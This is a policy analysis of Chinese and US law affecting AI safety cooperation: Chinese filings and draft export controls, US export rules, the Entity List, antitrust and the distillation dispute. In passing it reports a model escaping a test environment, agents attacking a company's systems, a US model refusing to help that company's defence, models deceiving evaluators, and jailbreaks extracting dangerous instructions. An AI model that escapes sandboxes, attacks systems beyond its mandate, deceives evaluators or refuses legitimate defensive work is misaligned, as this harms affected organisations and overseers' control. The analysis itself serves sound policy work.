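Since September 2025, a labelling rule has also required visible marks and hidden metadata on AI-generated content, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. In October 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding an article that supports AI development while stressing ethics and risk monitoring.

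None of these duties depends on how capable a model is. A modest chatbot needs a filing if the public can use it, but the country's most capable model needs none if its developer keeps it in-house. An in-house model could already help its developer's staff write attack code, or could itself escape a test environment.

### Who may look inside a company, and when

The CAC can examine a service before its public launch, through the assessment and filing, and again afterwards. Under the Interim Measures, its inspectors may require a provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data, how staff labelled it, and how the algorithm works. The provider must give the inspectors technical help, and they must keep its trade secrets confidential.

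The CAC has used these powers. In a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, it looked for models without a filing and checked how companies managed training data and content. By June 2025, platforms directed by Shanghai's CAC office had taken down more than 2,700 AI agents. But according to Mondaq, the published penalties mostly concern forbidden content and missing filings, so there is little sign that inspectors examine dangerous capabilities.

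An incident can also lead the authorities to get involved. Most network operators have four hours to report a cybersecurity incident to the provincial CAC office if it reaches at least the second-lowest of four severity grades. TC260's emergency guide for generative AI adds examples such as large data leaks and serious breaches of core socialist values. Companies are to report these immediately if they happen five times within 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users or could harm society. An agent that broke into another company's systems during training would probably trigger the general reporting rule, but one that only deceived its evaluators probably wouldn't.

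None of these rules gives foreign evaluators a right of entry. A draft ethics rule, which the industry ministry and other departments published in August 2025, would cover more of the development process than the Interim Measures do. It lists projects that would need a second review by experts, including highly autonomous decision systems.

### What the official guidance adds

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is much closer to foreign concerns than the binding rules are. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, warned that extremists could use AI to design and make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It also added a principle on preventing loss of control. People Daily Online's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* reports that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called this addition a "major leap". Version 3.0, released in September 2026, names the risks of AI systems improving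 themselves, deceiving evaluators and breaking out of test environments.

A manager at Alibaba or Moonshot can therefore discuss these dangers with foreigners and cite an official text. But the framework is guidance, so it does not require the manager to act on them, and it sets no capability level at which a company must test, report or stop.

What Chinese companies are free to agree to may change. In early November 2026, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planner, said the country intended to build security measures into AI development. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the commission was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines.

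### The draft export controls of October 2026

The Chinese rule that depends most directly on a model's capability is an export rule, and most of it is still a draft. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48. It proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies need a licence to export or may not export at all.

Six of the AI entries are outright prohibitions. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists what they cover:

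- AI that generates and adapts malicious code, if it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems;
- models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive legal class, and then offered as a service;
- high-performance agents used in critical infrastructure, defence or core government work;
- highly accurate systems for verifying whether content is synthetic, where they serve to control risks from data leaving China.

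The other 17 are restrictions, which means an exporter needs a licence. They include advanced agents, chip design, AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, and the technology for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. They also include models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class than core data. A model is exempt from that entry if its important data is already lawfully public, or if such data makes up no more than 0.1% of the total and the company meets further conditions, such as that the model does not reproduce the data.

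For safety coordination, the most important restriction covers the core technology of large models. This includes weights, key checkpoints (saved versions from training), source code, architecture and methods for faster training or use. It applies if a model meets any one of three tests:

1. training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer;
2. the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights;
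3. the model ranks in the global top ten on measures such as overall performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

The planned export curbs cover a model if it was trained on important data or if it is large or highly ranked. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) combines the two entries as if a model had to meet both conditions.

The ministries expect most exports to continue. In its question-and-answer statement of 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry promises "automatic licences" for several kinds of restricted AI export, including open-source releases, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. The controls do not cover technology that is already public, and access through an API, an app or a website does not count as exporting the model. Whether the controls apply therefore depends as much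 on what a foreigner receives as on which model is involved.

| What the foreign party receives | Proposed treatment of a restricted model |
|---|---|
| Answers through an API, app or website | Not an export |
| A lightweight version on the user's own device | Not an export, though nobody has defined "lightweight" |
| Access to a copy on the developer's own cloud abroad | Export; an automatic licence may apply |
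| Weights newly released for anyone to download | Export; an automatic licence applies |
| Unreleased weights, handed to one organisation | Export; an ordinary licence, unless an exception applies |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

An ordinary licence is an obstacle because China's existing regulations on technology trade require the exporter to obtain a letter of intent before negotiating in substance with the foreign party. A foreign safety team could find that its counterpart is not yet allowed to discuss the terms of a transfer.

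### What already applies

One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue replaces the draft, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register with the commerce ministry, and this applies even to exports that were already under way. Exporters must register before transferring ownership abroad, licensing use abroad, making a change that gives a foreigner ownership or control of the technology, or doing anything else the ministry specifies. The company must judge for itself whether its technology is on the list, and must tell the ministry the technology's recipient, destination, purpose and value, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026).

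ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, found no earlier case of the ministries requiring registration while a revision of the list was still a draft. Its analysts think Beijing is collecting data to help decide what to license.

DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies reported to have used the system. The Business Times' headline, *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026), overstates what happened. Its source is a 22 October post by Yuyuantantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster. According to the Chinese wording reproduced in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, the two companies had registered and had completed open-source releases and licensing abroad. The post does not mention an approval, and the proposed licensing rules were not yet in force.

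The post does show that registration can be quick, since both companies finished within six days of the announcement. It doesn't name the technologies, but one may have been DeepInfer, software for running models more efficiently, which DeepSeek released on 20 October. Colville thinks the draft could cover DeepInfer because the software speeds up a model that was then first on a popular usage ranking.

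### One model above 2 trillion parameters and one below

Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash show how the tests work. K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters. V4.1-Flash has fewer, as did every other DeepSeek model as of 20 October.

Neither meets the compute test. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that put the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. K3 meets the size test, so its core technology is restricted regardless of its ranking.

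V4.1-Flash is below the size threshold but would probably be caught by the ranking test, because it ranked first for usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. The draft names no ranking body, so the ministries could ignore OpenRouter, but Colville notes that two of China's main state news outlets use it to judge how popular Chinese models are abroad. If the ministries accept OpenRouter's ranking, the smaller model would be restricted too. The ranking test is harder to avoid than the size threshold, because a company can design a model with slightly fewer than 2 trillion parameters but can't easily keep a popular one out of every top ten.

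Both companies have published the weights, so the controls do not cover them. Sending a foreign partner an unpublished checkpoint or the training code would still be an export of restricted technology. If Moonshot trained a successor of the same size, its unreleased weights would also be restricted.

The other entries need separate checks, and outsiders can't do all of them. Only the companies know whether their training data included important data. It is also hard to judge from outside whether the ban on attack tools covers a particular model. Colville's summary of the ban includes escaping from sandboxes, and Ding and Anderson report that K3 broke out of a test environment at UK AISI, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites. This suggests that a future Chinese model could be both restricted because of its size and banned because of its behaviour, although one escape does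 not establish the high success rate that the draft appears to require.

### Giving a foreign tester weights or results

Suppose Moonshot wants a British or American evaluator to test the unreleased successor. The easiest legal route is an API, because the evaluator would send questions and receive answers while the weights stayed in China. Even then, Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns that the exemption for online services doesn't cover controlled files or technical documents that the company supplies with them. Whether the evaluator could receive architecture notes to help interpret a result would be a separate legal question.

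Sending the weights would almost certainly be an export. In the firm's view, a Chinese company that lends a copy for testing is exporting even if it keeps the intellectual property, because a licence to use a technology can be an export, just as a sale can. Moving the model to the company's own servers abroad also counts, even though nobody else takes control of it. ByteDance, for example, is recruiting safety researchers in California. If they needed a restricted model on American machines, ByteDance would have to treat the move as an export, though it would probably get a licence automatically.

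Testing inside China avoids most of this. If foreign evaluators worked on the company's premises in Shanghai and took home only scores, the model would not leave the country. This is an inference from the ministry's central test, which is whether restricted technology leaves China, and neither ministry has addressed visiting evaluators.

Results are harder to classify than weights. A score such as "54% on ExploitBench", which Zhipu published in August, describes a technology without transferring it. The working attack code that produced the score is more sensitive. The ministry has said that products made with listed technologies are not controlled, but it is unclear whether code written by a model counts as a product. A detailed method for getting a model to find vulnerabilities could itself be restricted technology.

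For software flaws, a rule already in force matters more than the draft. Since September 2021, China's regulations on vulnerabilities in network products have forbidden anyone to give details of an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory whose model finds a flaw in Chrome may tell Google, but not Anthropic or UK AISI. Zhipu's notices to the open-source projects in which it had found flaws were consistent with this rule, but a general agreement to exchange new vulnerabilities with foreign AI companies would not be.

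Several points remain open:

- Nobody has said whether a joint safety test counts as joint research that uses foreign resources. If it does, even a transfer of weights might get an automatic licence.
- The ministry's exemption for API access refers to restricted models. It has not said whether the exemption also covers a model that falls under the ban on attack tools, or a test version with its safeguards switched off.
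- China has no established procedure for automatic licences in technology exports. For imported goods they usually take ten working days, Colville notes, although the ministry implied that AI exports could go ahead as soon as the exporter reported them.
- ChinaTalk points out that the registration form asks about exports made without a contract, which may mean open-source releases and sharing within a corporate group.
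- National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) finds no rule on whether a very broad exclusive licence amounts to a transfer of ownership.

The ministry also promised easier exports for joint rule-making and capacity building among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. A request made through that organisation might therefore face fewer obstacles than the same request from a US company.

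### After the comments closed

The comment period ended on 15 November 2026, and no final catalogue was known as of early December. Two days after the deadline, Ding and Anderson still described the rules as a draft.

The 2023 revision took almost a year. The commerce ministry published a draft at the end of 2022 and the final version on 21 December 2023, according to *因时而变* (2024) by the law firm Han Kun. The revision cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134, and the ministry narrowed some entries on frontier technology after comments from industry. The next revision, which added battery cathode technology, took about six months, from January to July 2025. On either timetable, interim registration would last well into 2027. The thresholds could also rise or become more precise if the ministries respond to industry comments again.

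Some companies have already changed what they release. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before launching it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without publishing the weights. These changes came after the ban was proposed, but nobody has shown that the proposal caused them. The companies had other reasons for caution. In October, for example, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Zhipu's security review of GLM-5.3 took place two months before the draft appeared.

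The draft could also have the opposite effect. ChinaTalk observes that because public technology is exempt, a company has a reason to publish a large model before the rules become final. A developer rushing to release a model would have less time for safety tests.

### Secrecy, the Party and travel

Four other laws could limit what a company shares.

1. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires a security assessment before important data leaves the country. It also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. UK AISI and CAISI are neither, but a Chinese lawyer might still hesitate over CAISI, which belongs to the department that keeps the Entity List.
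2. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, bars companies from passing classified information abroad. The authorities have the last word on what is classified. The commerce ministry's registration form has a field for a technology's secrecy grade.
3. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it.
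4. The Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate. Under the Party's own constitution, any workplace with three or more Party members is to form one.

The National Intelligence Law matters most for what a foreign company sends to China. A Chinese partner can promise not to show an incident report to its competitors, but it cannot credibly promise to refuse its own government, so the foreign company should send only what it would accept the Chinese state reading. The law lets officials demand information, but that doesn't show how often they do so, or that the state reads everything a Chinese company receives.

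A Party organisation in a private company has no general legal power to veto contracts. Shareholdings can give the state more direct influence. In 2021 a state-backed fund took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. The visitors to the Shanghai conference reported that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. No company has publicly put a safety agreement to such shareholders, so how they would vote is guesswork.

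The travel limits are known from press reports and do not appear in any published rule. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that they might disclose confidential information, or that the US might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because their parent company held their passports. These reports are almost two years old and may be out of date. Employees of several Chinese companies have since worked with foreign specialists on the World Internet Conference's report, so contact is evidently possible. An organiser would still be wise to offer a meeting in China, or online, before inviting a Chinese researcher to San Francisco.

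### Manus

The Chinese government made Meta and Manus reverse Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese start-up that built AI agents, even though Manus had moved to Singapore. Meta signed the agreement to buy it in December 2025. The commerce ministry reviewed the deal, and the NDRC led a security review.

Neither moving its headquarters abroad nor having a foreign partner as large as Meta protected Manus. Beijing relied on its power to review investments. ChinaTalk reads Announcement 48 as making the outcome a general rule, because a change that puts Chinese technology under foreign control now requires registration and might later require a licence.

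The Manus case is weaker evidence about safety agreements, because Meta wanted to own the company, its technology and its staff's future work. An exchange of test methods would transfer none of these, and there is no public case of Beijing reversing one. It is still fair to infer from Manus that Beijing can cancel an agreement after both sides have signed it, so a foreign company should not depend on any arrangement that would be dangerous if it suddenly stopped.

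### Is a company's word worth less or more?

Some people think this state power makes a Chinese company's promise worth less, because the government can overrule it. Others think it makes the promise worth more, because a single regulator can require every company in China to do the same, which would also remove each company's fear that its competitors will cheat.

The Manus case supports the sceptical view, and so does Zhipu's decision to move its vulnerability findings to state databases. That decision would have broken any promise to give a foreign partner continued access to Zhipu's public ledger, whether or not an official told Zhipu to make the move. China has also used the catalogue as leverage before. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its US business was sold. Colville recalls that the commerce ministry disrupted supplies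 of rare earths in 2025 partly by processing licences slowly.

Other governments also overrule AI companies. AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of a less powerful version of Mythos to all foreign countries and foreign nationals. Anthropic could not have kept a promise to give a foreign partner access to that model. But a US company can challenge such an order in an independent court, while a Chinese company has little prospect of winning against the ministries on a matter of national security.

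The labelling rule best supports the optimistic view. The CAC published it in March 2025, and when it took effect that September, China's mainstream AI platforms introduced labels and explained them publicly. More than 30 companies in Shanghai also began recognising one another's hidden labels. Competitors adopted a common technical practice within six months, while the US companies' voluntary accord of September 2026 still had no minimum standards two months after signing.

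A regulator would need considerable expertise to tell whether a company had tested properly for biological risk, whereas anyone can see whether a picture carries a label. Companies tend to do best on what the regulator checks. Chinese chatbots have to pass political tests before launch, yet in 2025 the China Media Project still got dangerous instructions out of DeepSeek and Qwen. The CAC could probably require every public service to pass a catastrophic-risk test, but so far it hasn't. The Interim Measures would give it no authority over a model that its developer kept in-house.

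State control makes a Chinese company's promise to withhold something more credible if the state also wants it withheld, but it makes a promise to send something abroad less credible, because officials may stop it at any time. A promise to delay the release of dangerous weights is therefore more credible than a promise to warn a foreign competitor about them.

### A model with exceptional cyber capability

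The hardest case would be a Chinese company's model that matched the best US models at attacking well-defended systems. If such technology met the thresholds, the draft would ban its export, and the company could not lawfully publish the weights. Automatic licences would not help, because they apply only to restricted technology, not to banned technology. The draft would not stop the company from building the model or using it in China.

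Beijing would have reasons to keep the model for itself. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360 and a member of China's top political advisory body, said in June 2026 that such a weapon "cannot be held only by others". He called AI that finds vulnerabilities a national strategic asset, useful for both defence and attack. He had an interest in saying so because he was launching a competing product, but officials might not regard a dangerous capability purely as a hazard, for the reasons he gave. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks cyber activity in the region, also thinks Beijing increasingly sees these capabilities as strategic assets.

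The commerce ministry gives a different reason for the ban. Its spokesperson warns in Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* that non-state actors could use the technology against national security and "the shared security of humanity". The two motives are compatible, since a government can want to keep an attack tool away from criminals and also want it for its own agencies, as the US government may with Mythos.

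The developer would most likely offer the full model to state bodies and selected Chinese defenders, and publish a weakened version or none. One case counts against this forecast. Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 despite its cyber capability, and there is no public sign that officials tried to stop it. But that release came before the draft ban, and GLM-5.3 did not match the best US models.

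In such a case a foreign company should not count on the Chinese developer for an early warning or a copy to test. It could ask the developer to promise not to publish the weights. The ban would already require this, and a breach would be hard to hide because anyone could download the model.

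## Working out what an outside company may share

A US laboratory that wants to share safety information with a Chinese one has to satisfy US law before considering China's. Its lawyers would probably start with export law, where the answer depends on the recipient, then check competition law, the laboratory's own terms of service and any government order on a particular model. The laboratory can share most published safety work, but difficulties arise with information it has good reason not to publish.

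### What US export law covers

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to goods, software and technology. *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defines which items they cover. Items outside the EAR need no export licence from BIS, whoever receives them. Items the EAR cover may not need one either, depending on what they are, where they are going and who will receive them.

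"Technology" here means information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. A test score alone probably doesn't qualify, but a method for training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or for getting around its refusals, might.

The rules cover conversations as well as shipments. A spoken or written exchange with a foreign person can "release" technology, and a release in the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Explaining an unpublished method to a Chinese citizen in San Francisco is therefore legally much like emailing it to Beijing. The EAR apply to US-origin items anywhere in the world, so they also cover sharing the method at a meeting in Singapore, or a British laboratory passing on US technology.

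Four exclusions leave room for safety work:

- Published information. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the official text of this exclusion, covers material posted on an open website or distributed without limit at a conference that the interested public can attend. An invitation-only workshop would not normally qualify.
- Papers on their way to publication. A researcher may send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers if the intention is to make it public once it is accepted.
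- Fundamental research. Results that the researchers are free to publish are outside the EAR. If the company decides to keep them confidential, they can come back under the rules.
- Standards work. Technology with the lightest controls is exempt when a company releases it to help develop a standard, provided that the standard is or will be public.

The second exclusion suits work on reward hacking, the subject on which Chinese developers have been most open. Researchers at Anthropic and DeepSeek could write a paper on it together and exchange drafts, as long as both companies meant to publish the contents. They could not use the paper as cover for exchanging training code that neither company intended to release.

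All four exclusions favour openness, which can conflict with safety. If a laboratory finds a jailbreak that works on every major model, it can avoid the export restrictions by posting the jailbreak online, where criminals will also read it. Telling only the affected developers would be more responsible but requires more legal work. A company unsure whether it needs a licence can ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

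The rules on exporting model weights are less settled. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and Graylin and colleagues still listed the replacement as pending in July 2026. This uncertainty matters little for safety coordination, since no US laboratory has proposed giving its weights to a Chinese competitor.

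### What the Entity List changes

BIS added Zhipu and nine related companies to the Entity List on 16 January 2025. Its stated reason was that they advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research (Federal Register, 2025). Exporters need a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial.

The licence requirement for listed companies such as Zhipu covers even items that appear on no control list. A US laboratory could usually send DeepSeek an ordinary unpublished note on test design without a licence. Sending the same note to Zhipu would require a licence if it counts as technology, and BIS would probably refuse. Published papers are outside the EAR, so Zhipu may receive them. The exclusion for standards also applies, so working on a public standard is one of the few ways to do new technical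 work with a listed company.

The Entity List restricts what goes to Zhipu but does not stop others from using what Zhipu publishes. According to Graylin and colleagues, Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in its defence after OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, because a US model had refused to help. US evaluators can likewise download and test a GLM model. They need legal advice only if they want to share their findings privately with Zhipu.

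The Commerce Department set a precedent for solving that problem when it listed Huawei in 2019. It issued a temporary general licence that, among other things, let companies continue to tell Huawei about security flaws. The rule on Zhipu has no such allowance. A similar licence for warnings about dangerous model behaviour would allow little to be transferred, and lawyers would not have to classify a warning in the middle of an incident.

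MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that the listing would hurt cooperation, and the evidence since then is mixed. Zhipu has answered a foreign safety survey and disclosed more than most of its Chinese competitors, so the listing did not make it withdraw. But US laboratories' lawyers now have a reason to turn down private exchanges with Zhipu, which has otherwise been among the Chinese developers most willing to talk.

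### Which developers are on the list

As of early December 2026, Zhipu appears to be the only one of the nine main Chinese developers whose parent company is on the Entity List. Two others have come close.

DeepSeek is not listed, though an interagency panel approved adding it along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the Trump administration had held back to avoid friction with Beijing. The government could publish the listing at any time, and a US company would then need a licence even for kinds of transfer it had previously made without one. Any extended exchange with DeepSeek therefore needs a plan for stopping immediately.

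Alibaba's parent company is not listed either, but on 23 November BIS moved to list one of its Singapore units, Apex Enterprise Solutions, along with six other companies in Southeast Asia. The seven were the Commerce Department's first additions since October 2025. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that BIS cited a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Alibaba denied ever diverting restricted chips, and Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that Alibaba called the listing a mistake.

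Ownership complicates the check. At present, a listing does not cover a legally separate subsidiary unless the subsidiary is also named. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote a rule in September 2025 to change this, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the rule until 10 January 2027. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the rule would cover any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least 50%, so stakes of 30% and 20% would be enough. It would add any majority-owned Zhipu subsidiary that BIS missed. It would not extend the listing of Alibaba's Singapore unit to Alibaba itself, because it extends listings only from owners to the companies they own. The new date matches the end of the current US–China trade truce and may well change again if the truce does.

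Group meetings carry a further risk because the signatories of the AIIA commitments include Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, which the United States put on the list in 2019. A US company that presented unpublished technology to the signatories as a group would be exporting it to listed companies, even if it had come to speak to DeepSeek. Tencent is on a separate Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, which mainly restricts the Defense Department's purchasing and does not require exporters to get a licence.

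### Competition law

Competition law depends much less on whether a company's partner is Chinese. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and it applies to a pact between OpenAI and Anthropic as it would to one between OpenAI and Alibaba. A pact among the US companies may even be legally riskier, because they sell more of the frontier AI that Americans buy.

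Exchanging safety findings carries a fairly low antitrust risk. If Google tells Moonshot how a certain prompt defeats safeguards, each company still decides for itself what to sell, when and at what price. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The risk rises if the companies also discuss launch dates, prices or customers at the same meeting.

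An agreement on release dates or pace is different because it limits what competitors offer, so customers get fewer or later products. Antitrust law exists to prevent this kind of harm, and good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that the engineers could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. An AI company defending a joint pause would have to explain how its argument differed.

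The companies could reduce the risk by agreeing on a common test, such as one for bioweapons knowledge, and letting each developer decide for itself whether to release its model. That looks like ordinary standard-setting, unlike a joint promise to wait six months before release.

A company can seek limited official clearance by describing a plan to the Justice Department and asking for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The letter does not stop private plaintiffs from suing for triple damages, and it does not bind foreign regulators. The government is not known to have granted the waiver for safety talks that Anthropic suggested.

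An agreement with a Chinese company would also have to comply with China's Anti-Monopoly Law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology or products, with exemptions for purposes such as the public interest. Chinese companies may have an advantage over US developers in US courts. In 2021 a US appeals court threw out a price-fixing judgment against Chinese vitamin C exporters because Chinese law had required them to coordinate. If the Chinese government ordered its developers to pause, they could try the same defence. US developers would need an order or a law from the US government for similar protection.

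### Access to US models

A Chinese safety team that wanted to run its tests on Claude could not open an account. Anthropic does not offer its service in China, and in September 2025 it extended the restriction to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned by companies based in unsupported regions. OpenAI has blocked access to its API from China since 2024. These restrictions are company policies, so either company could make an exception for an agreed safety test if export law allowed it.

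Despite the restrictions, Concordia AI and an Alibaba group have both published comparative tests that include US models. The best US cyber models, such as Mythos 5, are harder to access.

The government can block foreign access completely, as it did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic suspend exports of a less powerful version of Mythos. The order made no exception for allies and covered foreign nationals as well as foreign countries, so it could affect a foreign researcher working in California. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that month that the administration was still debating how best to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

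Such restrictions keep dangerous tools from some attackers, but they also hinder defenders. One open-source security researcher told Axios that he uses frontier models to track how abilities such as finding software flaws are developing. He feared that losing access to the best US systems would leave defenders less able to anticipate what was coming as Chinese models improved.

### The distillation dispute

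Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely use it on their own models, but US developers forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this on a large scale. NDTV Profit reported totals of about 24,000 fraudulently created accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or nearly 700 per account. Anthropic attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot. It attributed only some 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

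Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, in some cases with confirmation from other companies. This is a standard way to trace coordinated accounts, and outsiders can judge whether it is reasonable. They cannot repeat the attribution, however, because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records.

The US government took up the charge on 8 September 2026. Three agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). They added that the firms had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". That goes well beyond what Anthropic's account data could show, and "probably" marks it as an intelligence judgement rather than a documented fact.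 China called the accusation "groundless".

A second Chinese reply, as the Trivium China Podcast summarises it, is that banning distillation is an unfair trade practice and evidence that the United States wants technological hegemony. This argument has some force, because US developers trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without permission, and now want to forbid others to train on those models' output. But it does not address the alleged fake accounts. A company that thinks a seller's terms are unfair can say so openly without creating thousands of fake accounts. Chinese developers could reply that they had no honest way to buy access. That is true of Claude, but using fake accounts to get it would still be dishonest.

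The dispute has damaged trust on both sides. To a US laboratory, a Chinese safety test of its model can look like distillation, since both involve large numbers of automated questions and sometimes requests for the model's reasoning. The laboratory's security staff may block the test before its safety staff hear about it. The two sides would have to agree in advance on which accounts to use, how many questions to send and what happens to the answers.

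Chinese developers hear proposals for restraint from companies that accuse them of theft. Lim and Kok note that Amodei, in his essay on slowing down, also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger for the US and the world". NDTV Profit reports that a DeepSeek engineer who worked on V4.1 rejected the proposed slowdown because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. The state newspaper China Daily called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". The engineer gave only his own view, and China Daily reflects the government's position more than any laboratory's, but a foreign company should expect to hear both objections.

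The accusations did not stop the two governments from talking. Twelve days after the agencies' statement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the governments had established an AI dialogue. The accusations may do more damage to relations between companies, because companies are the alleged thieves and victims.

### The Chinese grievance

Chinese contacts in Shanghai most often asked for companies to be removed from US lists, which they saw as a way for Washington to show good faith while giving up little. Graylin and colleagues heard that export controls and listings had replaced tariffs as the main complaint. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against designations they considered unjustified. Huawei was not part of the request, as it had accepted that its listing was permanent.

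No laboratory can grant this request. The committee that decides has members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury. According to the Federal Register notice on Zhipu, the committee can add a company by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove one, so the Defense Department alone could keep Zhipu on the list. Yet the same notice removed three Indian nuclear organisations, partly to support closer cooperation with India, so diplomacy is an accepted reason for removal, at least for a friendly country.

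Critics of delisting say it would give China real capability in exchange for goodwill. Zhipu's response to its listing casts some doubt on this. Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact* quotes the company as saying that the decision lacked a factual basis and that it already had all the core technology it needed. If it did, delisting Zhipu would transfer little, though the company had an obvious reason to reassure its customers. Even a delisted Zhipu could not freely buy the most advanced chips, because separate controls cover those for all of China. Graylin favours a conditional trial with a few less sensitive companies, which the voting rules would make easier to end than to start.

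The US government has since become more restrictive. Besides listing Alibaba's unit, it introduced a rule on 19 November that limits Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licence requirement for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Congress is also considering several bills to tighten export controls, and Eastland and Diaz report that OpenAI supports them. A Chinese developer could reasonably ask why OpenAI wants its cooperation on safety while lobbying to restrict its supplies.

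### Do chip limits reduce safety testing?

Some of the people in Shanghai who warned that a shortage of computing power leads to skimping on testing also blamed US chip controls for the shortage. They argued that if the United States truly cared about safety, it would let China have more chips.

The shortage is real. Graylin and colleagues heard that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the leading international ones, and that adapting models to Chinese chips takes up engineers' time. That leaves those engineers less time to build safety tests. Some safety research, such as retraining a large model to see whether a bad habit disappears, also needs a great deal of computing power. ByteDance evidently thinks computing power matters, since it promised its new safety team about as much as its model-building teams get.

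But the tests that Chinese developers most conspicuously fail to publish are cheap to run. One run of UK AISI's simulated network attack cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a hundred runs would cost less than $120. Concordia AI tests many companies' models without a frontier developer's budget. Biological testing can be expensive, but much of the money goes to specialists and laboratory work, which chip controls don't affect.

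How the companies use the chips they have also counts against the argument. NDTV Profit reports that Chinese developers released 16 models in a single month around the time of Amodei's essay. They could have tested fewer models more thoroughly. Plentiful computing power doesn't guarantee good testing either, since xAI has plenty and received a D- for risk assessment in the AI Safety Index. The best documented safety delay by a Chinese company came from Zhipu, the only main developer whose parent is on the Entity List.

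Chip limits therefore probably slow the kinds of safety research in China that need more computing power, but they do not explain why a company publishes no basic dangerous-capability tests of its flagship model. A foreign government could test the claim by licensing a fixed amount of computing time for safety evaluations only. Under the November rule, a data centre might need a licence to provide that time, and someone would have to check that the developer wasn't using it for training.

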